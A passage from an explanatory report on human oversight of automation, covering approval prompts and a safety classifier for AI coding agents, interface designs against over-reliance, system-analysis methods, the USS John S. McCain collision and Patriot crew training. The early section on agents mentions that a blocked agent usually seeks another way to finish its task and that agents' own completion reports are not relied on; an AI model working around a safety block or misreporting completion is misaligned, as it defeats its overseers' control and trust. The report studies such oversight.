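If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have added six to the classifier's 937, which is very little protection for so many interruptions. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

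These are a developer's own figures, published to support its product change, and they omit the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocks. The base-rate problem applies here too, since most blocks could be mistaken even if the classifier is accurate. But after a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, so most false alarms never reach a person who could tire of them. The company also reports serious unintended harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

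### Fewer prompts and cheaper mistakes

One alternative to constant prompts is to group decisions. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. The higher rate suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because they may reject many plans as a matter of taste. A sensible plan can also still lead to a dangerous command, which the user would not see.

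Another approach is to ask only about risky actions. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of dangerous commands and 1% of harmless ones. A user who has to approve every command sees 1,000 prompts for each dangerous one. The classifier cuts that to about 11, and roughly one prompt in 12 is for a dangerous command. This gives the user much more reason to stay alert, although 11% of dangerous commands would never reach the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

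Designers can also reduce the harm that a wrong approval does. A sandbox isolates the agent so that its errors don't affect anything else, but somebody has to configure it for each new task. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications. It labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Moving a calendar entry is reversible. An announcement that people have read is only compensatable, because the sender can correct it but not unsend it. Users also list what must not change, such as a flight booking, and a separate program checks the screen afterwards, so the system doesn't rely on the agent's report that it has finished.

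In a trial with 37 people, participants felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more than with a chat interface. Yang and colleagues kept the agent's results the same in both interfaces, so the gain was in how people felt, and higher trust without better results could even lead them to check less. The labels are also valuable because an action that the user can undo in a second risks only a small loss. By the rule for worthwhile checks, such an action rarely needs approval, which leaves the user's attention for the few irreversible actions.

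### Forced reflection

Some designs make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them with 199 participants making decisions with help from a simulated AI. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, another delayed the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. As a group, the designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

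A vendor that chose its interface based on customer satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the designs that worked best. Forced steps can also become habits. Some websites make users type a project's name before deleting it, which prevents accidental deletion. But someone who does this every day can paste the name without considering whether to delete the project.

Changing how a prompt looks can delay habituation. Anthony Vance and colleagues reported in 2018 on a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on mobile phones. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. A new appearance only gets someone to look again, and they still need enough information to decide.

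Pauses also take up operators' time. A ten-second pause on each of 100 prompts a day would add up to almost 17 minutes, which people would probably spend reading something else. The same pause before two irreversible commands would take 20 seconds.

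## How do you analyse people, machine and organisation as one system?

A ten-second pause or an approval prompt may be harmless on a quiet day but dangerous when the operator is already busy on the radio. To judge whether people can do everything a design leaves to them, an analyst has to put all their work on one list, including tasks nobody meant to give them, and compare it with the time, information and skill they will actually have.

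### From functions to a workable job

The surveillance drone with the redesigned mode indicator, which loiters over a chosen point until a low battery or a lost radio link sends it home, is a convenient example. An analyst would proceed in this order:

1. Draw the boundary around everyone and everything that can change the outcome. This includes the drone, the control station and the operator, but also the technician who enters the home position before take-off and the nearby airfield that knows where the helicopters are. A boundary around the Patriot van would have left out the command post whose order led to the launch at the F/A-18.
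2. List the functions, meaning what the system has to achieve, without yet saying who or what achieves it. "Stay clear of other aircraft" is a function. "Monitor the traffic display" is one way of performing it.
3. Record who performs each function in each mode.
4. Extract the residual functions left to people.
5. Ask whether a person could perform each residual function with the information, time and skill available.

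Part of the result for the drone might look like this:

| Function | Loiter | Returning home, link working | Returning home, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold height and course | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Judge whether the battery will last against the wind | Operator | Operator | Nobody |
| Notice that the position signal is wrong | Operator | Operator | Nobody |
| Stay clear of other aircraft | Operator | Operator | Nobody |

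The designers planned only the top row, so the operator got the other three functions by default and loses them all when the link fails. Training can't fill the cells marked "nobody", but the designers could give the drone a receiver for other aircraft's position signals, or the airfield could agree to keep helicopters away from the route home.

Where the operator does have a function, they may lack the information, skill or time to perform it. Judging whether the battery will last against the wind requires information that the old "LTR" indicator did not show, and the skill to estimate range in a headwind. Avoiding aircraft mainly requires enough time.

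Early advice on dividing work between people and machines listed what each does better. Paul Fitts and colleagues published the best-known list in 1951. These lists are a reasonable start, but they treat a task as the same job whoever does it. In *A Human-Automation Interface Model to Guide Automation Design of System Functions*, a thesis on the US Army's planned ground vehicles, Kennedy (2005) argues that automation changes soldiers' work, often in ways that nobody anticipated, rather than relieving them of tasks. For example, people now have to pass control back and forth, so "transfer control" belongs on the list as a separate function.

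### The timeline test

The timeline test compares two quantities:

time needed = time to notice + time to interpret + time to verify + time to act

time available = time from the first sign of trouble to the last moment at which the action still helps

Suppose a helicopter first appears on the drone operator's screen when it is 3 km from the drone and closing at 60 metres per second. It will reach the drone in 50 seconds. The figures below are estimates in seconds, and the last step includes the drone's own descent.

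| Step | Present station | With an alarm | With an alarm and permission to descend before asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the helicopter | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Work out that it is on a collision course | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Verify by radio | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Take over and descend clear | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Time needed | 55 | 43 | 23 |
| Margin | −5 | 7 | 27 |

The current station fails the test. The alarm saves 12 seconds and the rule change saves 20, so an analyst who looked only at the screen would have missed the larger improvement.

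Even with an average margin of seven seconds, about one attempt in five will take longer than 50 seconds if the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight seconds. The operator may also be busy when the symbol appears, and estimates from people who know what is coming tend to be too short. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes the same comparison for actions that plant operators take by hand during a fire. In its 2007 guidance, NUREG-1852, the commission looks for time to spare, partly because a demonstration cannot reproduce everything that would slow people down in a real fire.

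### The main methods

Analysts can fill in the list of functions and the times with several established methods.

| Method | What the analyst starts from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis | Manuals, observation, interviews | A tree of goals and subgoals, with the order of the steps |
| Critical-incident interviews | Experienced operators' accounts of difficult cases | The cues and judgements that experts use |
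| Cognitive work analysis | The purposes of the system and the constraints on it | A map of what people could do, including in situations nobody planned for |
| Workload simulation (IMPRINT) | Task times, error rates and workload ratings | Completion times and peaks of workload |
| Interdependence analysis | What each person and machine is able to do | A table of who can perform and who can support each task |
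| STPA | Control loops | Unsafe control actions, their causes and the constraints that would prevent them |

John Annett and Keith Duncan introduced hierarchical task analysis in 1967. The analyst breaks a goal, such as "bring the drone home early", into subgoals and writes a plan for the order and conditions in which people carry them out. Under Annett and Duncan's stopping rule, the analyst multiplies the chance of failing at a subgoal by the severity of the consequences, and breaks the subgoal down further only if the product is too large to accept. The tree is a good basis for the timeline test, but it is little help in analysing surprises because it describes work that somebody already knows how to do.

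Cognitive task analysis studies the thinking behind the steps of a task. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues described in 1989, an interviewer asks an expert to recall a difficult incident. Together they build a timeline of the incident. The interviewer then asks what the expert saw, expected and considered at each decision, and finally what a less experienced person might have done. An interview takes about two hours and can reveal cues that aren't in any manual. But people misremember, and a completely new system has no experts to interview.

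Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of Jens Rasmussen's work on Danish reactors, starts from the system's purposes instead of any particular task. The analyst links each purpose to the functions that serve it, and those functions to the physical equipment, so that someone facing an unforeseen fault can find other ways to achieve the same purpose. Later stages cover the decisions people must make, the strategies open to them, how they share the work and what skills they need. The method suits Bainbridge's problem of unforeseen faults, but the study is long and rather abstract.

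IMPRINT, a US Army Research Laboratory program, simulates work as a network of tasks. The analyst gives each task a range of times, a chance of failure and ratings of how heavily it loads a person's eyes, ears, thinking and hands. The program runs the mission many times and adds up the ratings when tasks overlap, so it may reveal that a radio call regularly coincides with a takeover. Kennedy used it to compare a baseline crew station with one redesigned around a model of how people process information. Kennedy cautioned readers not to overemphasise the statistical results, which is sensible because they can be no better than the analyst's estimates.

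Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out a more recent method, interdependence analysis, in 2014 for teams of people and robots. For every task, the analyst rates whether each team member can do it alone, can do it unreliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all, and then whether the others could help. For example, the drone cannot avoid a helicopter, the operator can do so unreliably, and the airfield could improve the operator's chances with a phone call. A conventional allocation would list only the operator for this task. The analyst uses the ratings to work out what team members need to see of each other's work, what they must be able to predict, and how they can direct one another.

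STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control, not necessarily of a component. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and examines every command. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it when the system needs it
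- the controller gives it when it causes a hazard
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

For each unsafe command, the analyst then asks why a controller might issue it. Often the controller has a wrong model of the process, the kind of mismatch Rushby used a computer to search for in an autopilot. A controller may be a program, a sailor or a headquarters, so the same diagram can include both a badly placed button and a missing training course.

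### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when its crew thought they had lost steering. The destroyer turned left into the tanker's path and ten of its sailors died, as the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) recounts. The steering had not failed. The Navy's own account, *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, gives the sequence:

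- At about 05:19, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered speed control moved to the lee helm, the station beside the helmsman's.
- At 05:20:39, the lee helm took the steering, which nobody had ordered. The rudder moved to its central position. The helmsman had been holding up to four degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship began to turn left.
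- At about 05:21, the helmsman reported a loss of steering.
- At 05:22:07, the lee helmsman answered an order to slow down, but only the port propeller shaft slowed. The imbalance turned the ship left faster.
- At 05:23:24, he matched the two shafts.
- At 05:23:58, the tanker struck.

The control structure, leaving out two more bridge stations that could also take the steering, looked like this:

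```
              COMMANDING OFFICER
                      |
      steering mode, who steers, who sets speed
                      |
                      v
     OFFICER OF THE DECK, CONNING OFFICER
                      |
            rudder and speed orders
                      |
        +-------------+--------------+
        v             v              v
      HELM        LEE HELM     AFT STEERING
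        |             |              |
        +-------------+--------------+
                      |
        take control, turn rudder, set speed
                      |
                      v
          STEERING AND SPEED SOFTWARE
                      |
                      v
         RUDDERS, TWO PROPELLER SHAFTS

 Feedback to the bridge: station in control,
 rudder angle, shaft speeds, heading
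```

In the software's computer-assisted steering modes, sailors at both stations had to act before steering moved from one to the other. In backup manual mode, sailors at any station could take over steering by themselves, so that those elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal choice, but the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had ordered backup manual at 04:36.

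False alarms had led Sanchez to stop trusting the navigation system, so he switched off a safeguard against the mistake that followed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, found that the system had raised alerts 63 times that August, mostly about steering and mostly cleared quickly. Two other captains agreed with Sanchez that its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters.

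#### Three unsafe control actions

An analyst could derive these from the diagram:

- The lee helm takes the steering when nobody has ordered it to move.
- The lee helm slows one shaft when the order is to slow the ship.
- The helm does not press the emergency override after losing the steering.

The override is a large red button that returns control to the station where somebody presses it. According to the NTSB findings that PassageMaker reprints, the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the button on the bridge when the helmsman reported the problem.

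The causes below come from the Navy's report, Miller and colleagues, and Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, which summarises the NTSB's evidence on the crew and the manuals.

| | Lee helm takes the steering | Lee helm slows one shaft | Helm does not press the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Small green text named the station in control | Touch-screen throttles gave no feel of a mismatch | The same small text showed that another station had the steering |
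| Training | Sailors could qualify without transferring control between stations | The same gap applied to speed control | Many sailors thought the button sent control to aft steering |
| Staffing | The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser without this system | His supervisor left the transfer half done to announce the emergency | The officer of the deck had qualified three weeks earlier |
| Procedure | The ship's instructions had no steps for moving steering between bridge stations | The instructions had no steps for linking the throttles, and no warning that some actions unlinked them | Pressing the button was the first step for a loss of steering, but the officer skipped it |

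The officer of the deck skipped that step because she believed the steering was already in backup manual mode. It had been, but the lee helm had since taken control of the steering in a computer-assisted mode. Her mistake was a mode error, because the step would have been unnecessary if she had been right about the mode.

Nobody has established who moved the steering. Miller and colleagues report that the three sailors at the console all denied doing it, while the Navy and the NTSB relied on digital logs to rule out a malfunction. An accident investigator needs to settle this, but a designer only needs to know that one person could take the steering by accident and that the others might not notice.

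The timeline test also shows why the crew's attempted recovery was weak. They sent sailors to aft steering, a backup station at the rear of the ship, and the first arrived 76 seconds after the steering moved. Aft steering took control after 142 seconds, lost it when somebody pressed the override on the bridge, and regained it after 168 seconds, 31 seconds before the collision. A sailor at aft steering had also taken over without checking the rudder setting there, which was 33 degrees to the left, and this briefly swung the ship further towards the tanker. In traffic this close, aft steering is a useful backup only if trained people are already stationed there.

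#### What an interface review would have missed

A good interface review would have caught the small text and the throttles. The NTSB criticised the touch screen because it "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback" (quoted in Task & Purpose), and found that the design made the operators' errors more likely. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, which describes building a replica of the console, questions whether any amount of training could have been adequate.

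Reviewers would normally test a console in its specified mode, here computer-assisted steering, and in that mode the protection against an accidental transfer worked. To learn that backup manual was common on the McCain and similar ships, they would have had to ask how captains used the system. They could not have learned from the screen that managers had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board, that the sailors misunderstood the red button, or that the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24. Only one of the seven recommendations in the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concerns design principles for the controls. The others cover steering modes, radio calls, written instructions, technical manuals, training and rest.

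These three unsafe actions were easy to pick out because the accident had already happened. Before the accident, an analyst would have had 20 possibilities to examine for the command to take the steering alone, since each of five stations could take it in four unsafe ways. The analyst would still have had to recognise which of the 20 mattered.

### Evidence on the methods

Analysts who study the same system often find different problems. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed studies of usability evaluation in 2001 and found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65% across studies. They measured agreement as the number of problems both evaluators found, divided by the number found by at least one of them. The evaluators were examining interfaces, and there is little reason to expect better agreement when analysts must also choose what to include in the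 system.

Individual analyses can be useful even when agreement between them is low. Suppose each analyst independently finds 60% of the hazards. Two analysts would have 36% of the hazards in common and find 84% between them, so their agreement would be 36 ÷ 84, or 43%. A third analyst would raise the share found to about 94%. It therefore makes sense to use several analysts and combine their lists, though the gain will be smaller in practice because they will tend to overlook the same obscure hazards.

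Fewer studies compare the hazards that each method finds, and these often come from people attached to one method. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel* (2016), a thesis from the university where Leveson developed STPA, argues that STPA satisfies the US military's system safety standard more completely than traditional techniques do. Leveson has also described a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute in which the organisers did not tell the analysts about a real incident, and only those using STPA found the scenario behind it.

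In a 2019 case study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts ask how each component could fail, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found almost all the types of hazard, but STPA found more software hazards, while failure modes and effects analysis, the older method, found more component failures. The two methods are better used together. A search for component failures would have found little in the McCain's steering and propulsion, where every component worked, but a ship also needs protection against a burst hydraulic pipe.

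Canady's (2023) thesis, *Safety in U.S. Navy Navigation Applying STAMP Processes to Surface Ship Collisions*, instead applies CAST to two of the Navy's 2017 collisions and compares the results with the Navy's own findings. CAST is the version of STPA for accidents that have already happened. The comparison can test whether CAST adds causes that investigators left out, but not whether analysts would have thought of those causes before the collisions.

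#### Cost and timing

Published studies seldom report what an analysis cost, so it is hard to say whether the more elaborate methods are worth the extra money. As a rough bound, an analysis is worth doing if it costs less than the losses it can be expected to prevent. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* puts the damage at more than $223 million. An analysis costing $2 million would pay for itself if acting on its results had even a 1% chance of preventing one such collision, without counting the ten deaths.

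Designers and managers complain that the results come too late for that. By the time an analyst has interviewed operators and modelled their work, the contractor may have settled the hardware and the number of seats. Later changes are slow. Two years after the McCain collision, the Navy was planning to fit physical throttles and simpler screens to 32 existing destroyers over seven years, according to Miller and colleagues.

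An analyst who starts earlier has less information. Kennedy modelled vehicles that the Army had not yet built, and the Pentagon cancelled them in 2009. Early work can still help, though. Neelam Naikar and Penelope Sanderson reported in 2001 on using the first stage of cognitive work analysis to compare bids for an Australian early-warning aircraft, while the buyer could still choose between designs. At that point, a rough list of residual functions is probably more useful than a polished simulation two years later.

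### Human systems integration and NUREG-0711

Human systems integration is meant to get these analyses done early and to make somebody responsible for combining them. The *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2022) divides the subject into seven domains: manpower (how many people), personnel (what kind of people), training, human factors engineering, habitability, safety and occupational health, and force protection and survivability. US defence policy requires planning to begin early in a programme and managers to analyse trade-offs between the domains. The separate specialists who assessed Patriot had no effective way to analyse those trade-offs.

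The McCain's bridge system needed such a trade-off. The Navy had told Congress that the system's main benefit was a smaller bridge crew, of as few as three people. A manager who recorded that saving under manpower should also have recorded a need for more training, because each remaining sailor had a more complicated console to master. The chief petty officer who trained the McCain's sailors had received an hour or less of instruction on the system.

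The Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017), which followed that year's accidents, found that the Navy had not modernised its bridges as integrated control rooms. It also criticised designers for adding automation to save money "without considering the effect to operators" trained on older equipment (quoted by Miller and colleagues).

Nuclear regulation puts similar work in a fixed order. NUREG-0711, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission last revised in 2012, guides its staff in reviewing how the designers of a plant have dealt with human factors. NUREG-0700, by contrast, covers the control-room interface itself. The main elements of NUREG-0711 correspond closely to the procedure for the drone:

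| Question for the designer | Element of NUREG-0711 |
|---|---|
| What has gone wrong in similar plants? | Operating experience review |
| What must the plant achieve, and who or what does each part? | Functional requirements analysis and function allocation |
| What does each task demand? | Task analysis |
| How many people does the plant need, with what qualifications? | Staffing and qualifications |
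| Which human actions matter most for safety? | Treatment of important human actions |
| What will operators see, follow and learn? | Interface design, procedure development, training programme development |
| Does the complete system work? | Verification and validation |

The sequence is valuable because the interface, procedures and training all draw on the same task analysis, so comparing them should reveal a gap in any one. The regulator can also refuse a licence if the work is poor, whereas a defence programme manager answers mainly to the department that wants the system in service. Following the sequence does not guarantee good analysis, because a designer can complete every element and still define the system too narrowly. The Navy did not follow even this sequence on the McCain, as it fitted the console in 2016 and waited until the autumn of 2018 to require captains to certify that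 their crews could transfer control between its stations.

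## How does the analysis set requirements for training and doctrine?

Sailors on the McCain's bridge had to transfer steering control between stations, notice which station had it and regain it after a mistake. The Navy could have turned each of these residual functions into a training requirement before it installed the console. To do this, an analyst asks what a person needs to perform the function, and keeps asking until the answers are specific enough to teach and test. Some answers, such as who is allowed to change the mode, belong in doctrine so that nobody has to work them out during an emergency.

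### From a function to a requirement

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines training as relevant practice with feedback. By that definition, a simulator is only a place where training might happen, and trainers first have to know what people need to practise. To find out, they break the job into activities, including mental ones, until they reach skills that trainees already have. They then devise situations that call for each activity, and trainees start with the simplest and gradually combine them. Hawley and colleagues warn against merely updating an older system's task list, which is cheaper but carries over the old division of work between people and machine.

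Suppose an air-defence battery has an approval mode, in which the computer classifies each track (an object that the radar is following) and waits for an operator's consent before it fires. Catching wrong classifications is then a residual function. The chain from this function to a requirement has seven links:

| Link | Question | Answer for this function |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What does the operator have to decide? | Whether to consent to fire or to hold fire and challenge the label |
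| Cues | What could reveal that the computer is wrong? | A friendly air route, an IFF reply, a second radar that sees nothing |
| Knowledge of the automation | What does the operator need to know to interpret the cues? | How the computer classifies tracks and which kinds it confuses |
| Standard | How accurate and how fast must the operator be? | Limits on missed errors, needless challenges and delay |
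| Practice scenarios | What situations call for the decision? | Unfamiliar air battles in which a few labels are wrong |
| Refresher interval | How soon does performance fall below the standard? | Measured by retesting |
| Time in post | How long must people stay for the training to be worthwhile? | Several times as long as they take to qualify |

A cue is most useful if the computer has not already taken it into account. If the computer labels a track as a missile because it is fast and descending, an operator who looks at the speed and descent again will probably agree. An air route through the same spot is new evidence.

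Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers about the difficulties of supervising the system. The interviews suggested that operators make identification errors when they know too little about how different objects move, lose their main communications, or have to divide their attention among several tasks. Practice scenarios should include all three conditions.

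#### Setting the standard

The standard has to limit needless challenges as well as missed errors, because an operator who challenged every track would catch every mistake but fail to defend against real threats. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tracks that the computer calls hostile are friendly aircraft. An operator who challenges 90% of the friendly aircraft and 5% of the real threats will make 9 correct challenges and about 50 needless ones. Most of even a good operator's challenges will therefore be unnecessary. Marking each needless challenge as a failure would teach crews to stop challenging, so it is better to limit how long a challenge takes.

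A short test cannot show that an operator meets the standard. An operator who misses one error in ten has a 35% chance of catching all the errors in a ten-error test, and the chance of catching every error falls below 5% only when the test has at least 29. But an operator who catches 95% of errors would fail a 29-error test more than three times out of four, so instructors would do better to keep a running record over months of practice.

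Operators must also meet the standard in complete air battles. Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could pass every individual task in sequence and still be "clueless" about the job as a whole.

#### Refresher training and time in post

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined studies of how skills fade without practice. The average loss was negligible straight after training but reached about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. Skills that depend on thinking faded more than physical ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar difference in 2014 when testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without the automation and recognising instrument failures. Challenging a classification is mostly a thinking skill, so operators probably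 need to practise it often.

Trainers can set the interval between refreshers by retesting operators who have not practised. Suppose operators catch 96% of errors when they qualify, 92% three months later and 87% after six months. If the standard is 90%, the average operator falls below it after a little over four months. A refresher every three months leaves some margin, although the weakest operators may need one sooner.

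Time in post matters because operators spend part of it learning. If each person stays for T months and takes q months to qualify, then with steady turnover:

share of operators who are qualified = (T − q) ÷ T

If people take 12 months to qualify, half of them are qualified at any given time with a two-year posting, and two-thirds with a three-year posting. If qualification took 24 months, a two-year posting would leave no qualified operators in post. A personnel office that sets the length of postings separately from the training can therefore cause a shortage of qualified operators, even if the training itself stays the same.

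#### The written requirement

With invented but plausible numbers, the finished requirement might read:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | Challenge a wrong classification before the battery fires |
| Who | The officer who gives consent and the assistant; either can hold fire |
| Conditions | Approval mode, up to 12 tracks, at least 40 seconds in which to decide, main radio link lost in a third of scenarios |
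| Standard | Hold fire on at least 90% of misclassified friendly aircraft and no more than 5% of real threats; decide within 30 seconds and give a reason |
| Knowledge | Explain what the computer tends to confuse and what it will do if nobody responds |
| Practice | At least 15 unfamiliar scenarios, with 30 wrong labels among many correct ones and a coach's feedback after each scenario |
| Refresher | Every three months, and after any software change that affects classification |
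| Time in post | At least three years, the first as an apprentice |
| Lapse | An operator below the standard may not give consent to fire until requalified |

The requirement includes the assistant because an officer can be wrong too, as on USS Gettysburg. It is also much narrower than "understand the system's limitations", so an inspector can tell whether a unit has met it.

### What trainees should practise

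Telling people that automation can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In a 2008 life-support experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned two groups that the diagnostic aid might be wrong, but only one group also saw it make a few wrong diagnoses in training. That group later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of them.

The participants who later accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. More checking should prevent some of these errors, but 24 participants were too few to show how many. The experiment also tested people soon after training, and a supervisor who then meets no failures for two years may go back to checking less.

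Seeing failures at random could also teach operators to distrust everything. Hawley and colleagues describe research in favour of "situation-specific trust", in which operators learn the circumstances that make the automation unreliable. An operator might learn, for example, that the computer is usually right about ballistic missiles but confuses steeply descending aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. Training can teach this only if developers find out where their system fails and disclose it, and Hawley and colleagues call for "brutally honest" reporting of reliability. They also doubt that even well-prepared operators will always judge correctly when to trust the system.

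The failures used in training also need to vary. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, caution that replaying the surprises of 2003 is not enough, because they represent a wider class of possible anomalies. A crew that repeatedly rehearses the Tornado incident may recognise only that incident. Hawley and colleagues also estimate that trainees begin to recognise a scenario after about three uses and learn to beat it instead of learning the job.

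#### Expertise or drills

Drills work for setting up a launcher, because the steps and their order hardly change. An air battle has no fixed order, and operators can reach the same good outcome in several ways. Hawley and colleagues argue that crews need to learn air battles as problems to solve, with an expert who explains why each decision was good or bad. They distinguish routine expertise, for when the system works as it should, from adaptive expertise, for when it does not. Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, so they would still teach the basics.

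They estimate that a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to learn, and they compare the Army's training times in 2006 with those of two similar jobs:

| Job | Minimum time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months, including maintenance training |
| Israeli Patriot officer | 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

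This comparison is a good reason to question the Army's schedule, but it does not show that longer training would have prevented the shootdowns. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the Israeli crews. The 31 months also include general officer training and time in a unit, so they contain far fewer than 5,000 hours of coached practice. Hours of practice are also an uncertain guide to performance. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found that differences in deliberate practice explained about a quarter of the variation in performance at games, but less than 1% in professions. Professional performance is hard to measure, which may partly explain the low figure.

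Both programmes have rules that make qualification depend on current ability, and these would be easier to copy than the programmes' length. In the Israeli system, operators automatically come off alert duty if they fail a periodic practical examination. Air traffic controllers who move to another centre have to qualify again there because the airspace is different.

#### What Patriot soldiers reported

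Drzymala and colleagues asked soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. Higher scores in the table mean greater potential harm, up to a maximum of eight:

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Inability to combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
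| Losing track of the mode | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 |

Automation bias ranked second to last, although it was central to how Hawley's team explained what happened in 2003. Most soldiers said their training stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the computer. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, were more worried about it. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that the top and bottom of the list are connected, because an operator who does not understand the system cannot recognise when its advice is odd.

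The soldiers also reported learning much of what they knew about the system on their own, particularly on deployment, when they were already responsible for it. Drzymala and colleagues recommend teaching operators why the system does things as well as which settings to change, measuring supervisory skills separately from the outcome of the battle, and training crews how to share work.

These were the opinions of 15 operators with an average of only 2.9 years' experience, and the researchers did not test whether their recommendations improve performance. People also cannot easily rank the harm done by something they do not know they are doing, so the low score for automation bias is poor evidence that the Army has solved the problem. The high score for system knowledge is more convincing, since soldiers had little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

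#### Skill loss after AI assistance

A 2025 study suggests that experienced people may lose skill quickly once an AI helps them. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and the AI highlights possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

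| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, no AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI switched off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI switched on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can become cancer, so a lower detection rate could harm patients. The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Inexperience is also unlikely to explain the drop, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

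But something other than lost skill may have changed. The study includes 1,382 examinations after the AI was introduced and only 795 before, so the doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before it was introduced. This is surprising if dependence on the AI was the only change, because randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or reverse.

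The study supports continuing to measure how well people work unaided, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much skill an air-defence operator would lose. The battery's trainers could hide the computer's label in some scenarios and ask operators to classify the track themselves. The results would show whether the skill was fading, and the practice would help maintain it.

### Turning the analysis into doctrine

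Doctrine has to put the battery in approval mode, allow the assistant to hold fire and require the command post to answer queries, because the training requirement assumes all three.

The default mode should be the one in which a crew's inaction does less harm. In airspace full of friendly aircraft, that is approval mode. Against a salvo of ballistic missiles, however, inaction in approval mode could leave a city undefended. The timeline test helps to decide when to switch. If operators need 30 seconds to challenge a classification and the expected attack allows only 15, they cannot check it properly before consenting, and commanders have to choose between automatic fire and a weaker defence. They can make automatic fire less risky by closing the airspace to friendly aircraft or limiting the mode to a particular sector.

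Doctrine should give only one post the authority to change the mode. Whoever orders a change should state the new mode aloud, and every crew should repeat it back. Automatic mode could also expire after a set time, such as 30 minutes, unless the same commander renews it. This would protect against the commander forgetting that automatic mode is on. The system would have to warn crews before it changed back, or the expiry would create an automation surprise.

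Each order needs a meaning in every mode. An analyst can check this with a table:

| Order | Approval mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| "Prepare launchers" | Launchers become ready; nothing fires without consent | Launchers become ready, and the computer may fire at once |
| "Hold fire" | Operators withhold consent | Operators set the firing lock |
| "Release fire" | Operators may consent to each shot | Operators remove the firing lock, and the computer may fire |

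The first row contains the trap that led to the 2003 launch at the F/A-18. Doctrine could forbid "Prepare launchers" in automatic mode unless the firing lock is on, but a designer could remove the danger more reliably by having the software set the lock whenever launchers return to ready.

#### Crew size

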